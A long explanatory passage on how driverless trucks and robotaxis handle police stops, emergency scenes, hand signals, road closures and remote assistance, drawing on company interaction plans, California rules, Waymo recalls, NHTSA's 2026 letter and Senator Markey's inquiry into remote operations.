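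On a Kodiak truck, the sign is a pair of flashing amber beacons on the sensor pods, where the mirrors would normally be. They flash at a different rate from the hazard lights. While they flash, the ADS cannot re-engage unless the Command Center authorises it, according to Kodiak's current instructions for crews.

The company's full plan is looser, since one passage lets officers approach a stopped truck when its hazard lights "and/or" beacons are flashing. Under the same plan, the truck turns on its hazard lights while it is still moving towards the shoulder, so an officer would do better to wait for the beacons.

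Other companies use different signals. In the *First Responder Interaction Plan* from PlusAI, a California developer whose trucks still carry human operators, a flashing amber light on the sensor pod means the system is engaged. This is the opposite of Kodiak's signal, so an officer who had learned Kodiak's would misread it. Bot Auto uses a blue lamp that is lit in autonomous mode and goes out once the truck has stopped and automation has ended. An unlit lamp is weak evidence that automation has ended, because the lamp could be broken.

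On Torc's older trucks, the officer had to climb into the cab and check two indicator lights beside the windscreen, according to Torc's *First Responder Quick Reference* (2023). Green meant the system was engaged, red meant it was available, and it was disengaged only when both lights were off.

| Company | Sign that automation is off | How a crew gets in or immobilises the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Kodiak | Amber beacons flashing | Switch on the outside of the cab; cab keys in a lockbox, with the code by telephone |
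| Bot Auto | Blue lamp dark | Cab access through the dispatcher, then parking brake and neutral gear |
| PlusAI | Amber lamp not flashing | Vehicle key in a lockbox, with the code by telephone |
| Torc | Both indicator lights off, inside the cab (2023 card) | Yellow button on the dashboard |

In February 2026, Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed 18 interaction plans from 16 companies, including plans for robotaxis. Few troopers will remember them all. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for First Responder Interactions* (2024) gives companies a standard framework for writing these plans, with 36 recommendations by Government Fleet's count. A common layout helps an officer find the right page, but lamps that mean the same thing on every truck would be more useful to an officer on a hard shoulder. Regulators could help standardize these lamps.

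### The call, the papers and the release

The officer next calls the number on the truck. Under Embark's procedure, the officer and the technician first confirmed which truck they were talking about and where it was. The technician then made sure remotely that the ADS was disengaged, and the officer checked this against the display on the truck's side. They discussed the reason for the stop only after these checks.

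Kodiak may ask officers for the location, the truck's number, the reason for contact, and their name, agency, badge number and callback number. Its staff can tell officers the state of the ADS, where the load is going, and details of the last inspection, including who did it and when. Officers can scan a code on the cab window to open the plan on a phone. Aurora's trucks have the side panel described earlier.

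Kodiak keeps the registration, proof of insurance and a printed copy of the plan in a box on the outside of the cab, at the rear on the passenger side. Bot Auto has a similar holder behind the cab. Embark locked its box and gave out the code by telephone.

An officer who stopped an Embark truck could leave a citation in the same box, for staff to collect at the end of the route. A notice left this way in California could go unread for a day or more unless the officer also mentioned it by telephone. In Texas, an officer can look up a truck's or an operator's authorisation on a state website, according to TxDMV's *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026). For those authorisations, the operator is generally whoever causes the ADS to engage. That may be a different company from the owner of the ADS, who answers for traffic offences.

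Nearly all of this relies on a mobile signal. On a remote stretch of west Texas, an officer with no signal could read the papers in an unlocked box but could not get a lockbox code or ask anyone to hold the truck. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), for a robotaxi, describes an outside two-way audio system that officers can use instead of their own phones, but it also needs a connection.

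When the stop is over, the officer tells the company, and the truck waits for its control room to release it. Officers often block the right-hand lane with their lights on while a truck driver pulls out, because a loaded truck gathers speed slowly. Under Embark's procedure, the technician could time the restart for when the officer has blocked the lane. If the truck was not fit to continue, Embark would fetch it.

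### The San Francisco stop of 2022

Officers have reason to care about how a stopped truck is released. In April 2022, San Francisco police pulled over an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary. It had been driving at night without headlights, according to *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of incidents in which autonomous vehicles stopped badly. Video from the local television station KTVU shows the robotaxi stopped in front of a police car with flashing lights. The robotaxi then drives off and stops again a little further on.

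Accounts of what happened differ. Quimby reports that Cruise told KTVU that after the car pulled away, Cruise staff took control and stopped it. Tandon and colleagues write that the car moved forward briefly after the officer had walked away, then stopped again with its hazard lights on. They do not mention staff. Nearly eight months later, Quimby wrote that it was still unclear why the car had left.

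The software may have treated the police car as something to give way to, and so treated the encounter as over once the officer walked off, although the traffic stop was still under way. Current truck plans address this by locking the automation once the truck has stopped. Kodiak's trucks need the Command Center's authorisation to re-engage it.

Bot Auto goes further, since its trucks do not restart their routes after reaching a minimal risk condition. Taken literally, this means the company would have to send someone to collect a truck stopped for a broken trailer light. That is the safest solution to the San Francisco problem and probably the most expensive.

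This kind of lock shifts the risk from software to people, because a remote worker can still release the truck too early. California's 2026 rules address this through the promise, described earlier, that remote staff will not move a truck during a stop unless an officer tells them to.

The state's earlier response was Assembly Bill 1777, the 2024 law that introduced the notice of noncompliance and the emergency telephone line. Land Line reported that its sponsor, Phil Ting, called it a direct response to incidents in San Francisco. The incidents he listed were mainly blocked fire engines, disrupted traffic, intrusions into crime scenes and a pedestrian dragged by a car, so the 2022 stop was at most part of the background.

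### Switching the automation off

Kodiak prefers that crews immobilise a stopped truck by calling the Command Center. As a fallback, a crew member can open a box on the outside of the cab and flip the "Clear to Launch Switch" to "OFF", which prevents the ADS from re-engaging without the Command Center's permission. Crews can use the switch without a telephone signal.

The box is on the driver's side, but Kodiak tells officers to stay on the passenger side, away from traffic. A crew that has closed the lane can reach it easily, but a lone officer at night has to step out beside moving vehicles. A second switch on the passenger side would solve this.

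Torc's sequence is longer. A first responder calls the company, takes wheel chocks from a compartment on the driver's side and blocks the wheels before touching the controls. The responder then presses a yellow Emergency Manual Override button on top of the dashboard to disable the ADS, pulls both parking brake controls and turns off the ignition. The last step is to switch off six battery disconnects, two under the driver's steps and four behind the cab.

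Chocking the wheels before climbing into the cab makes sense, because the truck's automation may still be active. Torc's card is for crews who find no company staff at the scene, which should be rare. According to the card, Torc's staff are in the cab, on foot nearby or in an escort vehicle. A door sign reading "AUTONOMOUS" means the cab is empty, which a fire crew arriving at a crash needs to know at once.

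On a Bot Auto truck, the ADS should already have disengaged by the time the truck stops. If a crew needs to get in, the dispatcher arranges access, and the crew sets the parking brake and shifts into neutral. Bot Auto asks for a call before anyone turns off the ignition.

These controls are all for a truck that has already stopped. If a wheel catches fire while the truck is moving, neither a motorist alongside nor police following it can use them.

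An immobilised truck still has to be moved off the road. Torc wants a qualified Torc driver to move its truck if it can still be driven, and sends one on request when the truck is not blocking anyone. Kodiak's trucks need a heavy-duty tow truck but can otherwise be towed like any other truck, and Kodiak asks crews never to push one off the road with another vehicle. Torc and Bot Auto both insist that crews make sure the automation is off before towing.

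Few patrol officers hold the licence to drive an articulated truck with air brakes, so they are less able to move a driverless truck than a driverless car, even if it has a steering wheel. In Austin in 2026, according to Tandon and colleagues, a robotaxi blocked an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting, and first responders steered it out of the way. If a loaded truck had been in the way, the ambulance might have had to wait for a qualified driver.

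### California's override rule

If a driverless vehicle has an override system that lets a person on the spot move it, California law requires the manufacturer to give police and firefighters access in an emergency, so that they can immobilise or move the vehicle, and to train them to use the system. But the statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, exempts commercial vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from these requirements and from having to carry a two-way voice device. The California DMV's announcement of the 2026 rules could give the impression that heavy trucks must provide override access and voice links, because it listed both among the main changes.

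The exemption for trucks leaves in place the dedicated emergency line and the requirement that the remote operator be able to immobilise the truck, let an emergency official move it, or move it as the official directs. The state therefore expects a fire crew to phone the line when it needs a truck moved.

The interaction plan partly makes up for the missing access. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the testing rules, requires every company's plan to explain how to approach the vehicle, tell whether it is in autonomous mode, cut its power and tow it. If the vehicle has an override, the plan must also explain how to use it to immobilise the vehicle and get it off the road. The company must review the plan at least once a year in light of incidents. It must also tell local police and fire agencies where to find the plan online at least ten business days before driverless testing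 begins.

The rules also require applicants to train first responders on the override system "referenced in" the statute. This requirement has no weight limit, but the statute exempts heavy trucks from the paragraph on that system, so it is unclear whether truck companies must provide the training. A truck company with a dashboard button would be wise to provide it anyway.

Some driverless vehicles have no controls for an officer to use. Einride's autonomous trucks have no cab, and several robotaxi designs omit the steering wheel. Their manufacturers have reason to object to any rule that assumes someone can get in and drive.

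The state addressed the objection in the override rule by including the words "if" and "equipped". The duty to share an override applies only if the vehicle has one, and nobody has to fit one. The issue also came up in the rules on reporting a vehicle that gets stuck and needs "manual intervention". After comments on the draft, California DMV expanded that term to include a remote driver supporting a vehicle without manual controls, as well as a person getting in and driving.

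This is a reasonable answer while the data link works. If a vehicle with no cab loses its link while blocking a road, the remote driver cannot move it and a fire crew has no steering wheel to use, so the crew would have to wait for a tow truck.

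## How a vehicle reads hand signals, road closures and emergency scenes

Near a crash or road works, people directing traffic often want a truck to keep moving, but in a lane it would normally avoid, past a red light, or slowly behind a patrol car. They signal this with an arm, a paddle, a line of cones or a flare, and expect the driver to understand.

### Why a gesture is harder to read than a traffic light

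A traffic light is fairly easy for software to read. It stays in one place, so the company can mark it on the truck's map along with the lanes it controls. It has only a few states, and one clear image is usually enough to tell them apart.

A person directing traffic may appear anywhere. The ADS has to distinguish that person from everyone else at the roadside and judge whether he or she has authority over traffic. It has to track the arm for a second or more, because a palm held still and a palm sweeping sideways can look identical in a single frame. It also has to work out which vehicle the person is addressing, and then give the gesture priority over traffic lights and lane markings.

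Drivers judge a person's authority to direct traffic by their uniform, a parked patrol car, and whether other drivers are obeying. To these cues Tandon and colleagues add eye contact, which is impossible with an empty cab. Clothing alone is a poor guide, because everyone in a road crew wears a reflective vest and usually only one is directing traffic.

Obeying someone who has no authority to direct traffic is more dangerous when they wave the truck through a red light than when they tell it to stop. An unnecessary stop is a nuisance and sometimes a hazard, but running the light puts the truck into cross traffic. A sensible design would therefore require much stronger evidence of authority before running a red light than before slowing down.

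Hand signals are harder to read at high speed. A loaded truck at 65 mph needs about 540 feet to stop and covers another 95 feet for every second the software takes to read a signal. If the software takes two seconds, it has to start reading the signal about 730 feet away. Even at 540 feet, a six-foot person spans only about 0.6 degrees of the view. A camera 3,840 pixels wide that covers 30 degrees would show that person about 80 pixels high, with a forearm about 11 pixels long. If the same camera covered 120 degrees, the forearm would be about three pixels long.

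### From body pose to driving plan

Many published systems start with pose estimation, in which software finds the joints of the body in each video frame and reduces the person to a stick figure. A classifier then labels the sequence of stick figures as a gesture such as "stop" or "go". The planner, the part of the ADS that chooses the path and speed, has to change what the truck does in response.

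Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat (2026), in *Gesture Matters*, built the first two steps for pedestrians' gestures. They used 180 outdoor clips filmed from the front: 53 of people signalling "stop", 28 "go", 48 thanking or greeting, and 51 making no gesture. Software marked 17 points on each body and scaled them by torso size, so that near and distant people gave similar numbers. The researchers calculated 76 measurements per clip, of which 71 described position, such as the average height of the right hand, and five described how the hands moved.

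A classifier that used only the position measurements was right 83% of the time. With movement alone it scored 67%, and with both it scored 87%. Always answering "stop" would have scored 29%, so the method works to some extent. But the test was small. The three scores match 45, 36 and 47 correct answers out of 54, and 54 clips is 30% of the total, a common share to hold back for testing. If the test did use 54 clips, adding movement to position let the classifier get two more of them right.

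The classifier had the most trouble with "stop" because people also raise a hand to say hello. These errors are serious because a vehicle that mistakes an order to stop for a greeting will keep going.

The choice of clips also matters. The team left out a side-to-side arm wave, labelled "Stop it!" in the original collection, because it did not fit their definition of a stop signal. Their list of meanings treats that movement as giving way. A motorist trying to warn a truck about a burning wheel might well wave this way.

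Police signals should be easier to read when officers use a standard set. A widely used Chinese dataset consists of 21 videos in which people act out the eight signals of the Chinese traffic police: stop, go straight, turn left, wait to turn left, turn right, change lane, slow down and pull over. A classifier trained on it learns to choose among those eight, but American officers have no equally uniform national set, and an officer at a crash often improvises. With only 21 videos, the software may also learn how a few performers move rather than what the signals look like in general.

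Vision-language models, which can describe a picture in words, could in principle interpret an arm signal together with the uniform, the wrecked car and the cones. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer tested several in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (2025), on acted and real traffic gestures that the models had not trained on. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, the models scored between 0.14 and 0.39, while descriptions written by experts scored 0.70. Models have improved a lot since, so these scores may well understate what current ones can do. A large model can also take a second or more to answer, and a truck at 65 mph travels about 95 feet each second.

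None of these studies covers the last step, in which the planner acts on the gesture. An ADS could classify an officer's signal correctly and still give another rule priority.

### A flagger on the motorway at night

Clips staged in daylight omit most of what makes hand signals hard to read at night. The federal manual on road signs and road works requires lighting where flaggers stand at night, except in emergencies. The hardest case is therefore a trooper signalling with a torch at a recent crash, where there may be no other lighting.

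At night, a trooper's sleeveless reflective vest shines in the headlights, but the arms giving the signal stay dark. The trooper may be holding a torch or lit wand, so the signal is a moving light. Patrol cars behind the trooper flash into the camera, and the *PaniCar* experiments found that flashing lights can make camera software fail to detect a whole car. Laser sensors work in the dark and may still detect the trooper, but at 500 feet they probably get only a few reflections from an arm.

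Research clips also make the task simpler than it is on the road. Mahdi and colleagues used video cropped to one person and trimmed to the frames that contained the gesture. A truck would have to detect when a gesture starts and ends among several people lifting cones, pointing and talking.

Most people a truck passes are not signalling to it, so false alarms are a bigger problem than they appear from the test scores. Suppose a truck passes 200 road workers a day and misreads one in a hundred as ordering it to stop. It would brake unnecessarily twice a day. Mahdi and colleagues' classifier made no mistakes on people who were not gesturing when it used position alone, but if it was tested on about 15 clips of such people, its true error rate could still be as high as 18%.

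### Closed lanes, cones and rolling roadblocks

Cones and closure signs seem no easier for a vehicle to read than a waving arm, even though they don't move. The best evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which has had to recall its fleet's software twice in 2026 over closed motorway lanes.

Waymo described the earlier problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that regulates the safety of vehicles as built. Waymo reported that its vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works in Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes where work was under way.

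On a 65 mph road, the federal manual allows crews to space cones up to 65 feet apart where the lane narrows and up to 130 feet apart along the closed section. At the wider spacing, a truck about 70 feet long could pass through the line without touching a cone. People treat a row of cones as a barrier because they know what it means, and the ADS has to draw the same conclusion from separate small objects.

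Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. In some cases, then, it may have detected the cones and still steered through them to avoid another hazard, a fault that better cameras would not fix.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. By 29 June, Waymo had updated them all with software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the vehicle when it may be in one. It also began flagging planned works in advance and let remote assistants do more to help a vehicle that strays into a construction zone.

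The earlier fix did not end Waymo's closed-lane incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

One robotaxi also tried to get past a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car weaves across the lanes with its lights on to hold traffic back, usually so that crews can clear the road ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, lists the attempt among the incidents behind California's freeway ban. Rivers adds that the vehicle briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. The ADS may have treated the patrol car as a slow vehicle to overtake. A trucker would recognise the weaving as an order to stay behind, even without a gesture or sign from the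 officer.

The California DMV called Waymo's freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide, and Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the company is still working on the software. Waymo can stay off freeways in the meantime because most of its trips are in the city, but a freight company that runs on Interstate 45 cannot.

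Truck developers write their own software, which may handle cones better. Their trucks also run fixed routes, so the developers can load planned closures before a truck leaves. That may not be enough, because the Phoenix roadworks were also planned, and a crash can close a lane without notice.

### Forgetting an order

Waymo's other recall in November concerned officers directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) has the fullest account of the 8 May 2026 crash that led to it. An officer waved a robotaxi to a stop at an intersection. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

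The software detected the officer, recognised the officer's authority and read the gesture correctly, but unlike a human driver, it did not retain the order once the officer was out of view. Waymo sent out a fix between mid-September and 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, so some of the fleet may have had the flaw for six months after the crash.

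Waymo's vehicles have made a similar mistake with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company said that its vehicles would stop for a bus, then move off before the bus had switched off its red lights or folded in its stop arm. The same passage mentions features meant to keep the vehicles from impeding buses and other priority vehicles, which suggests that one of these features may have contributed to the early departures.

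Waymo changed the software, and on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the change had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Austin's school district alone had documented 19 violations. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

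In these cases, and in San Francisco in 2022, when the empty Cruise car drove off during a police stop, the vehicle had stopped correctly. An ADS has to detect when an order has ended as well as when it began. A truck that waits for the officer to signal "go" could be stuck, because an officer who thinks the scene is finished may walk away without signalling. The truck should then contact a remote assistant rather than treat an empty road as permission to go. That helps only if the assistant can see enough through the cameras to tell whether the officer has left or is standing behind a van.

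### When stopping is the wrong answer

An automated driving system (ADS) usually responds to uncertainty by stopping. Tandon and colleagues argue that this reduces the risk the vehicle itself creates but relies on everyone else being able to work around a stationary object, which they often can't do at an emergency scene.

The most serious example cited is a robotaxi in Austin that blocked an ambulance heading to a shooting that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. The car hit nobody, so a safety record that counts only crashes would omit the incident. The published account doesn't make clear whether the delay harmed any of the victims.

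Driverless vehicles have also blocked traffic when there was no emergency. About ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. During a storm in Austin in 2024, several pulled over as designed but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. At a California hearing in 2024, officials described autonomous vehicles that instead failed to stop, driving through emergency scenes and into fallen power lines.

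Crash statistics mostly leave out events such as a blocked ambulance. The opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Streetsblog USA, 2026) accepts an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety finding that Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, but points out that the figure doesn't include such events. It argues that companies should demonstrate what a vehicle does when its confidence drops and who can then override it.

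Tandon and colleagues collected incidents in which stopping went badly, but nobody has a matching list of the times when stopping prevented a collision. Their cases prove that a stop can do harm, but not that vehicles would be safer if they stopped less often. The school-bus recall shows what can happen when a vehicle proceeds too readily.

The arguments against stopping and against continuing are both stronger for an 80,000-pound truck on a motorway. A truck that stops in a live lane blocks it completely, first responders usually can't drive it away, and a motorist who first notices it from 500 feet at 65 mph has about five seconds to react. A truck that continues into a crash scene, where people are on foot in front of it, has about twenty times the energy of a family car at the same speed.

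A truck that can't interpret a scene can also block emergency vehicles by stopping on the hard shoulder, the natural place for it to stop. When a crash has jammed every lane, fire engines and ambulances use the shoulder to get through, so a truck parked there half a mile before the crash could hold up the whole response.

A better default for trucks would be to slow down early, before the ADS has identified what is ahead. Stopping distance falls to about 140 feet at 25 mph, based on figures in the truck drivers' manual. At that speed, the ADS can observe an arm signal for several seconds, a remote assistant has time to look at the video, and the truck can still leave by an exit if there is one. Slowing down on an open road creates some risk of being hit from behind, but traffic near a crash is usually slowing anyway. The truck should stop in its lane only if the way ahead is blocked or someone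 with authority tells it to, and use the shoulder only if it has a fault or an officer sends it there.

This argument relies on physics and robotaxi incidents because there is almost no public record of how driverless trucks behave at emergency scenes. So few of these trucks are on the road that the lack of reported failures is weak evidence that they do better than robotaxis.

### NHTSA's letter of July 2026

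On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless systems that the agency had identified "a clear pattern" over several months of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders (NHTSA, 2026). The vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison rejected the defence that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the failure to detect them and respond properly a "functional insufficiency".

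Safety engineers use that phrase for a system that works as built but whose design or performance falls short of what the situation requires. A company can't refute that description by showing that no part was broken.

Morrison asked developers to put their resources into the problem immediately and said NHTSA would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. He also said the agency would keep using its enforcement powers. The letter set no deadline for a fix, no test to pass and no requirement to hand over data.

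*Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) notes that the letter also named no companies or incidents. That makes the alleged pattern hard for outsiders to check. The same article, from Reuters, reports that a Waymo vehicle in Dallas partly blocked fire engines on their way to a burning apartment building in late May. Waymo did not immediately comment. The trucking magazine Overdrive covered the letter in *Driverless developers must prioritize emergency responders* (2026) but cited no incident involving a truck.

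Neither NHTSA nor the developers appear to have published an account of the July meetings. The public follow-up was mostly rule-making. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, which announced the letter, the agency had begun work on performance standards for automated vehicles and on its first major guidance for developers since 2017. On 30 July it opened a docket for public comment on emergency responders, remote assistance and what companies should do after a crash, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). The agency also put $5 million into a three-year partnership to develop the standards. Truck News' *Bill would task NHTSA with creating safety standards for AVs* reports that Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill in Congress that would require minimum standards for how the vehicles deal with safety personnel.

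AutoSpies attributes the timing of Waymo's November hand-signal recall filing partly to talks between NHTSA and Waymo about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. Waymo called its two recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". That is a fair description of the hand-signal recall, since the fix was finished before the filing. The closed-lane recall is harder to describe as routine because it repeats one from the summer.

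The promised standards face a practical difficulty. By law, a federal vehicle standard has to be objective, so that anyone who repeats the test gets the same result, but no two officers wave in quite the same way. *ROBOPOL* (Arockiasamy, Comeca and colleagues, 2025) may offer a solution, although it was written for another purpose. It proposes a robot that directs mixed traffic, using gestures for people and radio messages for vehicles. A robot that repeats the same arm movement at the same speed every time would be good test equipment. The paper's view that human police can't communicate with automated vehicles is too pessimistic, given that the robotaxi in the May crash did stop for an officer's hand. Its trial involved only pedestrians and an electric bike, so whether a truck would obey the robot remains untested.

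Nobody seems to have published an independent test of how commercial driverless trucks or robotaxis respond to police gestures. NHTSA or a state could run a simple, useful test by putting each company's truck on a closed motorway at night and having someone in a reflective vest wave it down, wave it on and step out of sight behind another vehicle. It could then publish how often each truck responded correctly.

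## What remote staff can make a driverless truck do

When a truck's software cannot interpret a trooper's wave or a gap in a line of cones, the truck can send a request to a person in an office. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven developers of driverless vehicles what those people can do. Of the seven, only Aurora (2026) runs heavy trucks. The others, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, work mostly on passenger vehicles. Their replies are the most detailed public account of this work, but the companies wrote them for a critical senator and left a good deal out.

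### From the vehicle to a person and back

According to Aurora, when a truck meets something unusual, such as an odd road closure, it alerts a remote assistance specialist. The specialist sends back advice, and the ADS acts on it only if and when it can find a safe way to do so.

Motional, a robotaxi developer, says its car stops when it meets a situation it cannot resolve, then sends the remote agent the context and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked pick-up area. The automated driving system checks its surroundings again just before moving, and stays put if something is in the way.

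Waymo's cars do not always stop before asking a remote agent for help. In Waymo's letter, its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, wrote that the ADS keeps driving while it waits, that an answer takes seconds on average, and that in the vast majority of cases the ADS resolves the question before the answer arrives. In some requests, the agent only has to say whether a car is empty or clean, while in others the agent has to suggest a path round an obstacle.

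All seven companies told Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice, according to the Office of Senator Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo gave the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. But the report also cites a case, which the federal National Transportation Safety Board investigated, in which a Waymo vehicle relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

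The ADS can reject a path from remote staff when its sensors detect something in the way. It has much less to go on when it asks a question because it is unsure and a person gives the wrong answer. At a crash scene, the risky questions would be of this second kind, such as whether the man in the reflective vest is a trooper or whether he has finished directing traffic.

Nobody outside the companies can tell how often such answers matter. Markey asked how many requests each vehicle makes and what share of them change its driving plan, and all seven companies declined to say. Motional came closest, writing that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% when it replied. Those figures describe only the mix of requests, so the total could have risen or fallen.

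### Whether staff can stop a moving truck

The exchange Aurora described starts when the truck requests help, so a truck that has not detected a burning wheel will not start one. Aurora did not tell Markey whether a specialist who hears about the fire from someone else can start the exchange, or whether the specialist can advise the truck to pull over immediately. The ADS would probably accept a suggestion to leave the road at the next safe place. But an order to brake hard in the lane would not fit a design in which the software alone decides how to carry out a suggestion.

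Motional was the only one of the seven to explicitly describe a stop instruction. At an emergency scene, for example, its agents may direct the car to move or to stop safely while they assess the situation, but the ADS still chooses how to carry out the instruction. Tesla listed several commands its staff can send, including a short nudge forwards or backwards, a system restart and a new destination, but no command to stop.

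Markey did not write to Kodiak. Kodiak's Command Center holds a lock on stopped trucks, which would keep the burning truck on the shoulder once someone or something had got it there.

The argument for giving staff a button that stops the truck regardless of what the ADS detects is that the software itself may have failed. Staff who have good reason to believe a trailer is on fire should be able to stop the truck even if the ADS detects no fire. The main argument against the button is the risk of misuse. Aurora told Markey that nobody, inside or outside the company, can remotely control its trucks' steering, brakes or accelerator, so an intruder who got into the remote assistance system could not drive one. If the system included a remote brake, that intruder could stop every truck in the fleet in a live lane.

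An instruction to pull over that the ADS must follow, but at a place it selects, would provide most of the benefit. An intruder could still use it to strand trucks on the shoulder, so companies would need to protect it well. It also would not help if the ADS were malfunctioning, which is a reason to keep a separate way to cut engine power.

What remote staff can do depends partly on what they can see. Zoox's remote staff, called tacticians, use a tool that shows what the automated driving system detects and its planned next action. Aurora did not describe what its specialists can see. On a truck with all its sensors on the tractor, such as Torc's, a specialist might see smoke trailing behind in daylight but would struggle to see the rear wheels. The specialist may therefore have to order a stop based only on a caller's report.

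Aurora compared its specialists to the dispatchers who advise human drivers today. The comparison works for a road closure but is weaker for a report of a burning wheel, because a driverless truck has no driver aboard who can check the mirror.

### Remote driving and the half-second

A remote driver controls the truck through the data link, so any delay in the link directly affects the driving. If the hazard is straight ahead and the remote driver only has to brake, a half-second lag at 65 mph adds 48 feet to the truck's stopping distance of about 540 feet, a manageable increase of 9%.

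Steering is harder. A truck 8.5 feet wide in a 12-foot lane has 1.75 feet to spare on each side. If it is pointing two degrees off line, it drifts about 1.7 feet sideways in half a second, using up nearly all of that margin before the remote driver's correction reaches the wheels.

Half a second is a reasonable assumption for the delay. The Office of Senator Markey collected one-way delays from the companies, in letters and follow-up correspondence, but a remote driver has to wait both for the picture to arrive and for the command to return. Waymo reported a median of 250 milliseconds to its overseas centres, which would make half a second for the round trip if both directions are equally slow. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from the car and 80 back, a total of 380 milliseconds, during which a truck at 65 mph travels about 36 feet.

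| Company | What remote staff may do | Stated one-way delay | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | None given | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | Ann Arbor, Michigan |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path; direct the car to move or stop | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | Las Vegas |
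| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | United States |
| Tesla | Suggest or change the path; drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | None given | Austin; Palo Alto |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 ms to US centres, 250 ms to those abroad | Arizona; Michigan; Philippines |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | 333 ms at worst | United States |

The companies measured these delays themselves. Markey's office cites a 2019 study suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance, and concluded that each company had picked its own.

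When remote staff advise a truck, the link usually causes less of the delay than the person does. If a specialist watches the video for 20 seconds before telling a truck to pull over, the truck covers about 1,900 feet in that time, compared with 48 feet during a half-second link delay. For a truck that needs to stop, how quickly a person picks up the request and decides matters far more than the millisecond differences Markey's office emphasizes. The companies published much less about those response times than about the link.

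A delayed connection is less of a problem at walking pace, so the companies that allow direct remote control limit it to very low speeds. Tesla's staff can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. At that speed, the car travels about seven feet during a half-second delay. Tesla says it uses this rarely, to move a car from an awkward position without waiting for somebody to arrive.

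Waymo says it has no remote drivers, but a specially trained agent can prompt a stopped car to creep forwards at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, to move out of a lane on a fast road and fully onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used this tool outside training. A similar tool would be useful for a truck stuck in a live lane, but someone would need to check for clearance along the whole trailer, which swings inside the path of the cab in a turn.

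### When the link fails or nobody answers

Under Aurora's safety requirements, if a truck sends a specialist a request and gets no response for any reason, the ADS carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Motional, Nuro and Waymo told Markey that their vehicles also find a safe place to stop if the connection fails.

Markey's office takes this as a concession that the vehicles depend on remote staff to get through uncertain situations. The office is right that a vehicle that pulls over because it got no answer could not finish its trip alone. The stop itself can still be safe if the ADS can find a good place without help, but there may be no such place on a motorway with a closed shoulder or in a crash queue where ambulances are using the shoulder.

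A truck may also lose its connection when it has not asked for help. Motional's cars stop when this happens, partly so that the company can keep track of its fleet. A truck crossing west Texas could lose its signal several times in one trip, and stopping on the shoulder each time would create more danger than it removed. If it keeps driving, no message can reach it during the gap. At 65 mph, it would travel nearly 11 miles in a ten-minute gap, and a fire can do a lot of damage in that time. Aurora told Markey that it plans for its trucks to keep operating when the network fails, but it did not say how long a truck may run without contact. None of the companies said how often connections drop.

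One failure can also affect several vehicles at once. Cruise blamed the 2023 stoppage of its robotaxis in North Beach on a music festival that had overloaded the mobile network. A truck company that relies on a single network could have the same trouble along a whole stretch of interstate. Connecting each truck to a second network would make this rarer.

### Who the staff are

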